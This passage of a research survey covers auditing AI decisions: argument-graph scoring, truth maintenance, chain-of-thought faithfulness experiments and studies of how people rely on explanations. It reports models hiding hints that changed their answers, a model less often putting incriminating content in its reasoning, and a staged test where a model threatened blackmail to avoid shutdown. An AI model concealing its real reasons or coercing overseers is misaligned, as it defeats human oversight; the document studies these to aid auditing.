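The result therefore stays between 0 and 1. If an argument has supporters or attackers of its own, the program first calculates that argument's strength by the same method.

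For the supplier, the combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the attack is 0.6, which gives a result of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the assistant accepts that the goods are safe. The specialist knows that the two plants share no equipment or staff, so she raises the strength of the argument about the old plant to 0.95. The attack now exceeds the support by 0.05, the result falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the assistant rejects the claim.

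Freedman and colleagues state that changing a score or adding an argument will have a measurable effect on the output. This is an advantage over arguing with a chatbot, whose reply to an objection is hard to predict. But a change in the result doesn't always change the decision. For example, if the specialist lowers the score of the argument about complaints to 0, the result drops only from 0.65 to 0.60. When scores are at the extremes, the result may not change at all. If one supporting argument has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 regardless of the others.

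The specialist also has to attach the objection to the right part of the graph. Treating the point about the old plant as an attack on the inspection would be natural, since that is what it discredits, but it would leave the claim with a higher score than it had at the start. With a score of 0.95, the objection reduces the inspection's strength from 0.8 to 0.04. The combined support is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52, and with no argument attacking the claim directly, the claim's score is 0.76.

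This happens because the formula treats a lost reason as missing support, not as evidence against the claim. A claim with no direct attacker can never fall below its base score. In the purchasing network, by contrast, the approval goes OUT when it loses its last justification. A company that uses DF-QuAD for safety decisions would therefore need to add a direct argument against the claim whenever a check is missing, such as "nobody has inspected the new plant".

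### Finding the change that would alter the result

People can also use the formula to find which scores would have to change, and by how much, to reverse the decision. With a base score of 0.5, the supplier fails when attack exceeds support.

| Change to the original scores | Combined support | Combined attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Raise the old-plant argument to 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
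| Lower the inspection to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Lower the absence of complaints to 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

To reverse the decision, the old-plant argument would need a score above 0.9, or the inspection would need one below 0.2. Changing the argument about complaints can't reverse it alone. An employee with little time could therefore ignore the complaints and investigate the two plants.

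Finding what to change in a larger graph requires a search. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a loan application that fails because the argument for rejection ends up stronger than the argument for acceptance. The method looks for changes to the starting scores that would reverse that order, giving priority to those with the smallest total change. Someone first has to choose which scores may change. This has the same effect as deciding which beliefs in a TMS are assumptions, because the answer can't include any other scores. Sometimes no permitted change works, and the search can miss one that does.

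A person may also want to change how relevant an argument is without changing its score. The specialist doesn't doubt that the inspection took place or that it was done well. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each link its own weight, which the program multiplies by the strength of the argument. If the specialist sets the weight of the link from the inspection to 0.25, the inspection's contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Support and attack are then equal at 0.6, and the result is 0.5. The inspection keeps its score of 0.8 for claims about goods from the old plant, where it is still relevant.

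The result of this tie also depends on the threshold. Freedman and colleagues describe a claim as true above 0.5, while *MArgE* (2025), a follow-up that combines arguments from several language models, also counts 0.5 as true. The specialist's correction would therefore stop the order under only one of these rules.

Yin and colleagues find useful changes by calculating how sensitive the result is to each link, then adjusting the weights step by step until the result reaches the desired value. They tested this on artificial graphs that resembled recommender systems and neural networks. The tests show that the calculation works, but not that people can tell relevance from credibility when they use it.

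The specialist still needs evidence that a change is justified, as with the smallest withdrawals in an ATMS. A salesperson who wanted an unsafe supplier approved could use the same table to learn which score to dispute.

### Correcting one case or every later case

In the system of Freedman and colleagues, the specialist's new score affects only one claim. This works for a fact about one supplier, such as where its goods come from. But a general principle, such as the requirement that an inspection cover the plant that makes the goods, also applies to other suppliers. When the assistant considers another supplier next week, the model writes new arguments and assigns new scores, so it may repeat the mistake and the specialist would have to correct it again.

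In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present ArgEval, which they designed to make general corrections last and applied to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first reads clinical guidelines and builds a graph of arguments about each treatment. Each argument has a condition specifying which patients it applies to. For a new patient, the model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the description. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and calculates the result with DF-QuAD. Changing an argument's score in the general graph affects every later patient who meets that argument's condition.

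The researchers wrote 360 patient descriptions by combining different ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. They assessed 9 treatments for each description, for a total of 3,240 decisions. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended.

In a case study, the researchers examined how a version of ArgEval with moderate results handled a single patient. It correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, but it ranked a higher dose and surgery above a suitable chemotherapy drug. The graph for the higher dose contained sound objections about elderly patients, but the arguments in favour outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments. The graph for surgery contained the reasons against operating, but the model had failed to apply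 them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The researchers fixed this by rewriting the descriptions of two of the characteristics that the model extracts.

These two corrections, both prompted by one patient, raised the share of scores that matched their labels from 80.1% to 87.8% across all 360 patients, or about 250 more matches. Correcting a single case could not have had this effect. The error about surgery also shows why people need access to more than the scores. A physician who lowered the general score for surgery would have made surgery less likely for patients who could benefit from it.

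The test favoured lasting corrections. A third of the descriptions were of patients with a tumour in the thalamus, and half were of patients aged 75 or older, so a mistake about either group appeared many times. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves and measured both together, so the effect of each is unknown. The matching rule was also lenient, since any score between 0.25 and 0.75 agreed with at least two of the three labels. After the corrections, ArgEval scored higher than the same language model did when it simply rated each treatment, but only by the equivalent of about three of the 3,240 decisions.

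Errors in a shared graph last too. The 16 versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the labels, depending on the model and how it built the graphs. Dejl and colleagues attribute this range to flaws in the general graphs. Those flaws affect every later patient, and a mistaken correction would too.

### Does the graph give the model's reasons?

Freedman and colleagues compare an argument graph to a decision tree, a model whose rules are also its explanation. They conclude that the graph must be faithful, meaning it gives the reasons that actually produced the result. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) call such explanations "by definition faithful".

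The claim holds for the last step. In the supplier example, the result is 0.65 because of the three scores, the base score and the formula, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But a decision tree contains the whole route from the data to the decision, whereas an argument graph starts only after a language model has chosen which arguments to write and how to score them. If the model gave the inspection 0.8 because the supplier's name was familiar from its training text, the graph would look the same. The purchasing network could also leave out the reasoner's actual grounds.

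The base score can hide even more of the reason for a decision. ArgEval has an option in which the model also scores the treatment itself. In the supplier example, the model might then give the claim a base score of 0.2 instead of 0.5. With the same three arguments, the result would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the assistant would reject the claim. The arguments still favour the supplier, but the low base score outweighs them, and the graph contains no reason for that score. The versions of ArgEval that used this option performed particularly poorly.

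Other researchers draw narrower conclusions. *MARS* (2026), which presents a system for analysing malicious software, also applies a fixed rule to claims that a language model writes. It notes that people can repeat the calculation from the stored claims, but that this doesn't show that the claims are correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning. A second run might also produce different claims. *ARGORA* (2026) tests which arguments matter by changing parts of its graph, and claims to explain only the explicit decision mechanism.

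A model's stated reasons can still differ from its actual ones, just as they can in ordinary text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations of its own answers can vary between runs on the same input. The employee can therefore check the purchasing assistant by having it write and score the arguments several times. If the inspection gets 0.8 in one run and 0.3 in the next, the result of 0.65 is much less certain than the formula suggests.

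The model's scores are also hard to dispute because they have no agreed scale. Freedman and colleagues expect that people would differ widely in how they score the same argument, so they judge the model's scores by whether the scores lead to correct decisions. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of obtaining such scores and found that asking the model directly for a number probably works best, though it used fairly small models and ran each experiment once. Even if the finding holds for larger models, the specialist still wouldn't know what evidence would make 0.95 a better score than 0.6.

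The specialist can still use the graph to change the decision without knowing why the model chose 0.6, because the program calculates the result from whatever score the specialist enters. Not knowing the model's reasons matters more for later cases. If the model favours familiar suppliers, it will keep giving them high scores, and the specialist will have to correct each graph without finding the cause.

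### Mistaken corrections and people who disagree

All of these systems assume the person making a correction is right. TeachMe's trial used colleagues who knew the answers, and ArgEval's designers corrected their own system. In ordinary use, a specialist might misremember the rule about certificates, or an employee with a friend at the supplier might deliberately enter a false one.

People correct a model because its beliefs may be wrong. If a program checks each correction against those same beliefs, a check strict enough to stop false corrections can also stop true ones. In one of TeachMe's failures, the memory contained the correct fact that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves. The program retrieved this fact and used it to build a valid argument for the right answer. But the model scored the fact at 0.045 out of 1 for truth, so the program chose a worse argument.

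Checking the consequences of a change may work better. Before the company accepts a change to a shared graph, the program could apply it to past orders and list every decision that would change. This would take little computation in a system like ArgEval, which needs the language model only to extract the facts of each case. If a small change to the score for inspections would get twelve more suppliers approved, a second person should examine the change. The list would also help catch honest mistakes, since the specialist may recognise an order for which the decision should not have changed.

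The company could limit the damage by applying a new correction to only one case until someone with the right authority approves it for general use. It should also record each correction's author, date and evidence, so that people can find and reverse it later. However, the same error may recur while the correction waits for approval, and in medicine the delay could harm patients.

Disagreement is harder because both people may be acting in good faith. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues designed TeachMe for a single user and warn that its memory could collect conflicting facts, because people might contradict themselves, mean different things by the same sentence, or hold different beliefs about the world. They cite Wikipedia as an example of a site with procedures for settling such conflicts. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, likewise write that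 such systems still need rules for resolving disagreements.

The right procedure depends on the kind of disagreement. Yin and colleagues apply weighted links to film recommendations, where each person can have different weights because one viewer cares more about acting and another about writing. The company can't use separate weights for each person when it judges safety, because it has to make one decision about whether to place the order. If two people disagree about whether the inspector visited the new plant, they need the inspection report. If they agree about the visit but not about how much it matters, the program can show whether their disagreement affects the decision.

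Averaging their scores would hide the problem. Suppose the purchasing manager scores the old-plant argument at 0.6 and the specialist scores it at 0.95. The average is 0.775, which is below the 0.9 needed to reverse the decision, so the order goes ahead with a result of about 0.56. The average looks like a compromise, but it leads to the same decision as the manager's score alone. It would be better to record both scores and both results, and to tell the person who signs that the order depends on which score is right.

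## Is the recorded reason the real reason?

Before people argue about a recorded reason, they need to know that it influenced the decision. If the purchasing assistant chose a supplier because its name was familiar, an afternoon spent checking the inspection report won't change how the assistant chooses next time. A record that is worth arguing with has three properties:

- The system acts on the belief.
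- The stated reasons produced the belief.
- The record includes every reason that mattered.

An assistant's record of a belief and its reasons can mislead in three separate ways. The assistant might store "supplier approved" while the program that sends out orders reads an older list of suppliers, so the belief has no effect. It might cite an inspection when it relied only on the supplier's name. Or it might have relied on both the inspection and the name but recorded only the inspection.

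*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets similar criteria for a faithful explanation. Changing a stated step should be able to change the conclusion, and the conclusion should depend on the stated steps rather than on an unstated reason. The explanation should also include all the computation that made an important difference. The paper adds sound reasoning as a looser criterion, because a model can reason badly and a faithful explanation would then contain the bad reasoning. That explanation would be more useful for finding errors than one that gave good reasons the system hadn't used.

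### What a truth maintenance system guarantees

In a TMS, the stated reasons produce the belief, because the program computes every label from the stored justifications. An employee who reads that the approval rests on a certificate and an inspection sees the same entries that made it IN, even if the reasoner favoured the supplier for its low prices. In that case, the record misstates why the reasoner proposed the approval but still shows correctly what supports it now. If the certificate fails, the approval goes OUT however low the prices are, unless it has another justification.

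The guarantee covers only the recorded steps. "Certificate issued" is IN because somebody entered it, and the TMS can't determine whether that person read the certificate or took the supplier's word for it. The record also doesn't explain why a rule's author wrote it, which is the gap Clancey found in MYCIN. Another program may also remove the most expensive suppliers before the reasoner receives the list. Every justification for the remaining suppliers can then be accurate, yet nothing in the network explains why the company never considered the ones that were removed.

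Some agent memories can only partly guarantee that the recorded reason is the real one. Tether's links determine which verdicts the agent sees as settled, but a language model wrote the links, and the program can't check whether they match the reasons anyone had for reaching a verdict.

### Why a model's written reasons are different

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads these steps as it continues, so they can influence the answer. But the question and what the model learned in training can also influence it, and no separate program makes the answer follow from the steps.

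Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, its answer described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method gives the right sum, but the description left out the lookup table.

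In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to 4, but measurements of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A TMS would reject such support as circular.

Researchers often rely on written reasoning more than these cases justify. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. They estimated that the central claims of 21.7% depended on the text reflecting how the model reached its answers. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

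### Experiments with planted hints

To measure how often a model's written reasons leave something out, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they know it influenced the model and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The five hints that were in words made a model switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. Young also used a second method that searched for telltale phrases, then passed only the remaining cases to a panel of language models.

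| Hint | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
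| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The hint about an earlier answer most closely resembles an agent retrieving its own past verdict from memory, and by the judge's count, models disclosed this hint least often. The judge's rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly.

The two methods disagree most on cases involving the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any reasoning with words such as "the professor believes", while the judge assessed whether the answer depended on that opinion. Young didn't have people label a sample of the cases, so nobody knows which method was more accurate.

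The wording of a hint may also affect how often a model discloses it. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. Even at the higher rate, many answers leave out a reason, though the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

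Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user would read. A simple keyword check found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are shorter, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a company that stores only an agent's final explanation would lose most of the disclosures in its reasoning.

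### Influences that arrive through tools

What an agent reads while it works may also influence it, such as e-mails showing that a manager likes a certain supplier. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 open-weight models. They gave each model a question together with evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that fetched it, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

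One judge read only the answer and decided whether it took the preferred side. Another read only the reasoning and looked for a decision to tailor the answer. The researchers then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a decision:

unrecorded rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For all 15 models, this rate was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the preference came through a tool. Agents often retrieve their memories through tools, so the result may also apply to memories.

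Some answers may have matched the preferred side for other reasons. If so, the reasoning correctly left the preference out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the evidence, but the rates may still overstate the hidden influence.

Instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer, the gap between tools and messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models recorded their decisions less often when the preference was in the user's message.

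The researchers also asked a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read both the answer and the reasoning. Reading the reasoning added at most 0.02 to its score, and had no detectable effect when the preference came through a tool.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

If a hint changed the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the record is incomplete, but the stated reasons may still be true. The hint might have led the model to notice a fact that supports the suggested answer, and the model might then have relied on that fact and written it down. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on related grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the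 hint didn't influence its reasoning.

A monitor can also use an incomplete record. To catch an agent stealing money, the monitor needs the reasoning to show signs of theft often enough, but doesn't need it to describe every influence on the agent. Barez and colleagues accept this use and object only to treating the text as a sufficient explanation. But monitoring this way may be getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so developers also need ways to audit models that don't rely on that text.

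### Removing or reversing a reason

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing it and running the decision again. Suppose the purchasing agent recommends a supplier in 18 of 20 runs and cites the passed inspection. The auditor changes the report to say that the inspection failed, and the agent still recommends the supplier in 17 of 20 runs. The inspection result apparently made little difference to the recommendation. The auditor needs repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer might be due to chance.

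Barez and colleagues suggest a strict version of this test, in which a statement is irrelevant if its opposite leads to the same answer. This can wrongly dismiss a reason when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. For example, a waiver can keep the approval in place when the inspection fails, so an auditor also has to test combinations of reasons. Ten stated reasons make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own set of runs, whereas a TMS can work out the result from its stored justifications.

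The auditor also has to choose whether to change the evidence or the written reasoning. Changing the inspection report tests whether the inspection matters at all, while changing the sentence about the inspection in a half-finished chain of thought tests whether the model uses what it wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes the second approach, inserting errors to see whether they carry through to the rest of the reasoning.

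This test can fail when a model corrects an error without recording the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, when it adds up the sides. An auditor who changed the 16 would see no effect on the answer and might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't needed the longest side.

Removing all of a model's written reasoning can show whether a bias started there. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, found that specious numbers influenced them nearly as much as a plausible method did. Four models showed this weakness whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first, so correcting the written steps would probably not have removed it.

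These changes can only reveal reasons that someone already suspects. To find out whether the supplier's name matters, the auditor has to think of replacing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) narrows the search by restarting a model's reasoning from different points and comparing the answers. This can show whether a hint acts at one step or as a slight bias that builds up over several, but the researchers had planted the hint, so they already knew about it.

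An auditor has to test whether the recorded reasoning is faithful even when the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that the last step, from the reasoning to the answer, tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer, so an auditor with little time could start with those cases.

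### Asking about each premise and watching what the agent does

Another test is to ask the model, separately from the argument, whether each stated premise is true. TeachMe already does this when it chooses between arguments. If the purchasing agent cites a valid certificate but answers "no" when asked whether the certificate is valid, the auditor has found a conflict that needs explaining. A "yes" proves less, because the agent may give that answer without having used the certificate in its decision.

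Yes-or-no answers can also depend on wording, so the auditor should rephrase each question and ask about what the answer implies. A model that answers yes when asked whether a certificate expired in June should also answer yes when asked whether it was invalid in July. If it doesn't, the auditor can't treat the first answer as a settled belief.

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its own reasoning before it acts or updates its memory. The agent looks for faults such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and conclusions that the evidence doesn't justify, then repairs only the faulty steps. Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available information supports it. This standard is useful, but it doesn't show what caused the decision. If an agent records that it chose a supplier because the supplier passed inspection, the evidence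 could support the inspection result even if the agent chose the supplier for its name.

To find out whether a system acts on a recorded belief, an auditor has to compare the belief with what the system does. If the purchasing agent's memory contains the sentence "these certificates are valid for two years", the auditor can ask the agent to schedule a renewal without mentioning the two-year period. If the agent picks a date three years away, it didn't base the schedule on the stored sentence.

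The same behaviour can have different causes, though. An agent that schedules the renewal after two years may have read the sentence, learned the rule in training or copied the date from an earlier order. The auditor can separate these explanations by changing "two years" in the sentence to "four years" and running the task again. An agent may also behave differently if it detects that the task is a test, and researchers have found some evidence of this inside the models.

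### Looking inside the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, presents a way to look for unwritten reasons. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates long lists of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a pattern in these numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand texts to separate this general tendency from the details of any one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the set of patterns the J-space. With the lens, people can read a ranked list of words at any point in the processing.

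Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a test in which a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout, though it was in neither the question nor the model's answer, 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This is a removal test on a reason that the model never wrote down. The changed answer shows that the model used the pattern, which the readout alone could not show because the pattern might have been a by-product.

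To test whether the J-space was special in this respect, the researchers also asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the whole by their measure, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another concept's, that concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder.

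The method also showed that an auditor who relies only on behavioural tests can trust a model too much. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an e-mail assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

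A readout that shows no hidden reason doesn't rule one out, because most of the processing lies outside the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model was using the fact that the text was Spanish in a way the method didn't reach. If a familiar name affects the purchasing agent in the same automatic way, its effect may never appear in a readout.

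The readouts are also hard to interpret as beliefs. The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers call it approximate and incomplete. An auditor who saw a word such as "inspection" in a readout would know that the subject was active, but not whether the model accepted that the inspection had passed. The auditor also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses J-space readouts to look for unfaithful reasoning by comparing how ideas develop inside the model with how they develop in its written steps.

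### Do language models have beliefs at all?

All these tests assume that a language model has something worth calling a belief. A critic could object that it only produces likely text, whereas a real belief stays the same however the question is phrased, responds to evidence and fits with the believer's other beliefs.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They checked whether models gave the same answer when a question was reworded, and whether a model that accepted "a viper is a vertebrate" also accepted that a viper has a brain. Consistency across wordings was below 70%, and the results for implied statements were mixed. They also edited the model's parameters to change one belief at a time and recorded which other answers changed. The resulting graph contained many nonsensical dependencies. They concluded that the models had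 the qualities of believers only to a limited extent.

Those models had about 100 million parameters, while some of the models in Gema and colleagues' study have more than a trillion. We can probably infer little about current models from the old scores, but the tests still apply. The tests also treat belief as a matter of degree, so an auditor can measure how stable a model's answers are on one subject without deciding what the model is.

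Hase and colleagues defend the word "belief" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument about raccoons. Someone could call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but would still predict the animal's behaviour the same way. The label is justified if it helps people predict what the animal will do. Hase and colleagues note that strict definitions of belief would also exclude much of what people sincerely say.

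*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean an evidence-based commitment that a system stores, updates and allows to influence its actions. It makes no claim that this resembles human belief. An auditor can then ask, without needing a theory of mind, what changed, what evidence supported the change, whether the source was reliable, and whether the new belief should persist or spread to other agents.

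This definition works best for a sentence in a memory, because the auditor can point to the sentence and its history. For something a model learned in training, "belief" is a summary of many answers, and the summary may be poor. The purchasing agent might say "two years" when someone asks about the certificates but use three years when it calculates a renewal date. The auditor can record both results and the circumstances of each without deciding which one the agent really believes. The company should correct the calculation first, because it determines when the company renews a certificate.

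## Do explanations help people find wrong beliefs?

A record can show the system's real reasons without helping the person who reads it. The purchasing network correctly shows that the supplier's approval is based on a passed inspection, but an employee may sign the order without noticing that the inspector visited the old plant. For about thirty years, researchers have studied how people use explanations from machines, and their studies measure four different outcomes.

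| Outcome | What a study might ask the employee |
|---|---|
| Trust | Would you let the assistant approve similar orders? |
| Understanding | What does the approval rest on? |
| Agreement | Do you accept that the order may be placed? |
| Detection | Is anything in the reasoning wrong, and where? |

Only error detection bears directly on auditing. More trust and agreement are good when the assistant is right, but they make its errors harder to catch. Understanding helps, but an employee can repeat the whole chain of reasons for the approval without doubting the inspection.

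### Early experiments on acceptance and understanding

For *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system gave three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, an account of its strategy, and a justification, meaning the grounds for a rule. Clancey had found that MYCIN lacked such grounds. The auditors found the system's advice more acceptable when it was explained, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify.

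In those fields, people's acceptance of a conclusion is a poor measure of whether its explanation succeeded. If a system wrongly clears a company's accounts, a convincing explanation makes the auditor more likely to accept the mistake. Southwick warned in 1991 that an explanation can make people happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they need to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether people can act on a conclusion or refute it.

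Horridge and colleagues instead studied how well people understand justifications. They showed OWL users a set of axioms, asked whether a conclusion followed, and used the answers to test a score for how hard a justification is to understand. The score depends on more than length. For example, it rises when a justification mixes many kinds of statement, or when something meets a condition only trivially. Suppose an ontology states that a supplier is low-risk if all its complaints are minor, and that a new supplier has no complaints. It follows that every new supplier is low-risk, because a supplier with no complaints has none that aren't minor, but a developer could read both axioms several times without seeing this.

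A developer who can't see why a conclusion follows will struggle to choose which axiom to repair. But testing whether people can tell that a conclusion follows doesn't show whether they would notice a false axiom.

### When people accept wrong answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and these explanations can make people accept wrong answers more often. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prewritten answers attributed to a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

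Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who saw either or both were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In a system built to answer explanation queries, an employee who is satisfied with the first chain of reasons won't ask what else supports the approval.

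People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result depends on very few examples.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the advice. They checked 29 decision tasks from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 tasks did not allow verification, and in 21 of these the team did no better. In the other three the team did do better, but so did people who saw only the advice and the AI's confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, the team did better than either alone. These results fit the proposal, but five tasks is a small sample, and Fok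 and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

One of the five tasks was to decide whether a maze had a way out. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can quickly check whether a path the AI has marked crosses a wall. By contrast, an AI that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. Those words might all be praise even though the review ends by calling the film terrible, so people still have to read the review to check the AI's answer.

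*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, they accepted it less often when they had an explanation, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced this error further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people partly choose how much to rely on a machine by weighing effort against reward.

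A short calculation shows how this choice might work for the employee. Let s be the time needed to make the decision without the assistant, v the time needed to check its explanation, p the chance that its advice is wrong, and L the loss from acting on wrong advice, also measured in time. Assume for now that a check catches every error, after which the employee has to make the decision alone. The expected costs are:

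- pL for accepting the advice unchecked
- v + ps for checking the explanation
- s for ignoring the assistant.

If s is 180 minutes, v is 10, L is 6,000 and p is 5%, the three options take an average of 300, 19 and 180 minutes, so checking is clearly best. If p is only 0.1%, accepting the advice takes an average of 6 minutes and checking it takes just over 10. An employee who thinks errors are that rare saves time by signing without reading. The employee may also sign without reading when errors are common if the company bears the loss.

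A designer can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Fok and Weld considered verification more important than faithfulness for a single decision. If the path an AI marks leads out of a maze, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. They left auditing out of their argument, and faithfulness can matter more there. An auditor who wants to predict how the assistant will treat the next supplier needs to know the reasons it actually used.

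### Checking the reasons in a network

A justification network makes many checks easy because it divides a conclusion into small steps. The employee can check that the certificate is valid by comparing one entry with the issuer's register.

A failed check doesn't always show that the conclusion is wrong. Fok and Weld note that a marked path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Likewise, an employee who rejected the order because the inspection was worthless would be wrong if the supplier had a waiver.

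To check a comparison, a person needs to see the reasoning about the other options as well as the chosen one. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI claims to have marked the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to that exit would help little, but showing the shortest paths to all three would let a person check the claim. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant reports that it chose the cheapest approved supplier, the employee needs the other suppliers' prices and the reasons for any rejections.

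Missing reasons are the hardest to check, because the reader has no entry to examine. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each read one explanation in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important premise or step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Participants reported whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

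| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
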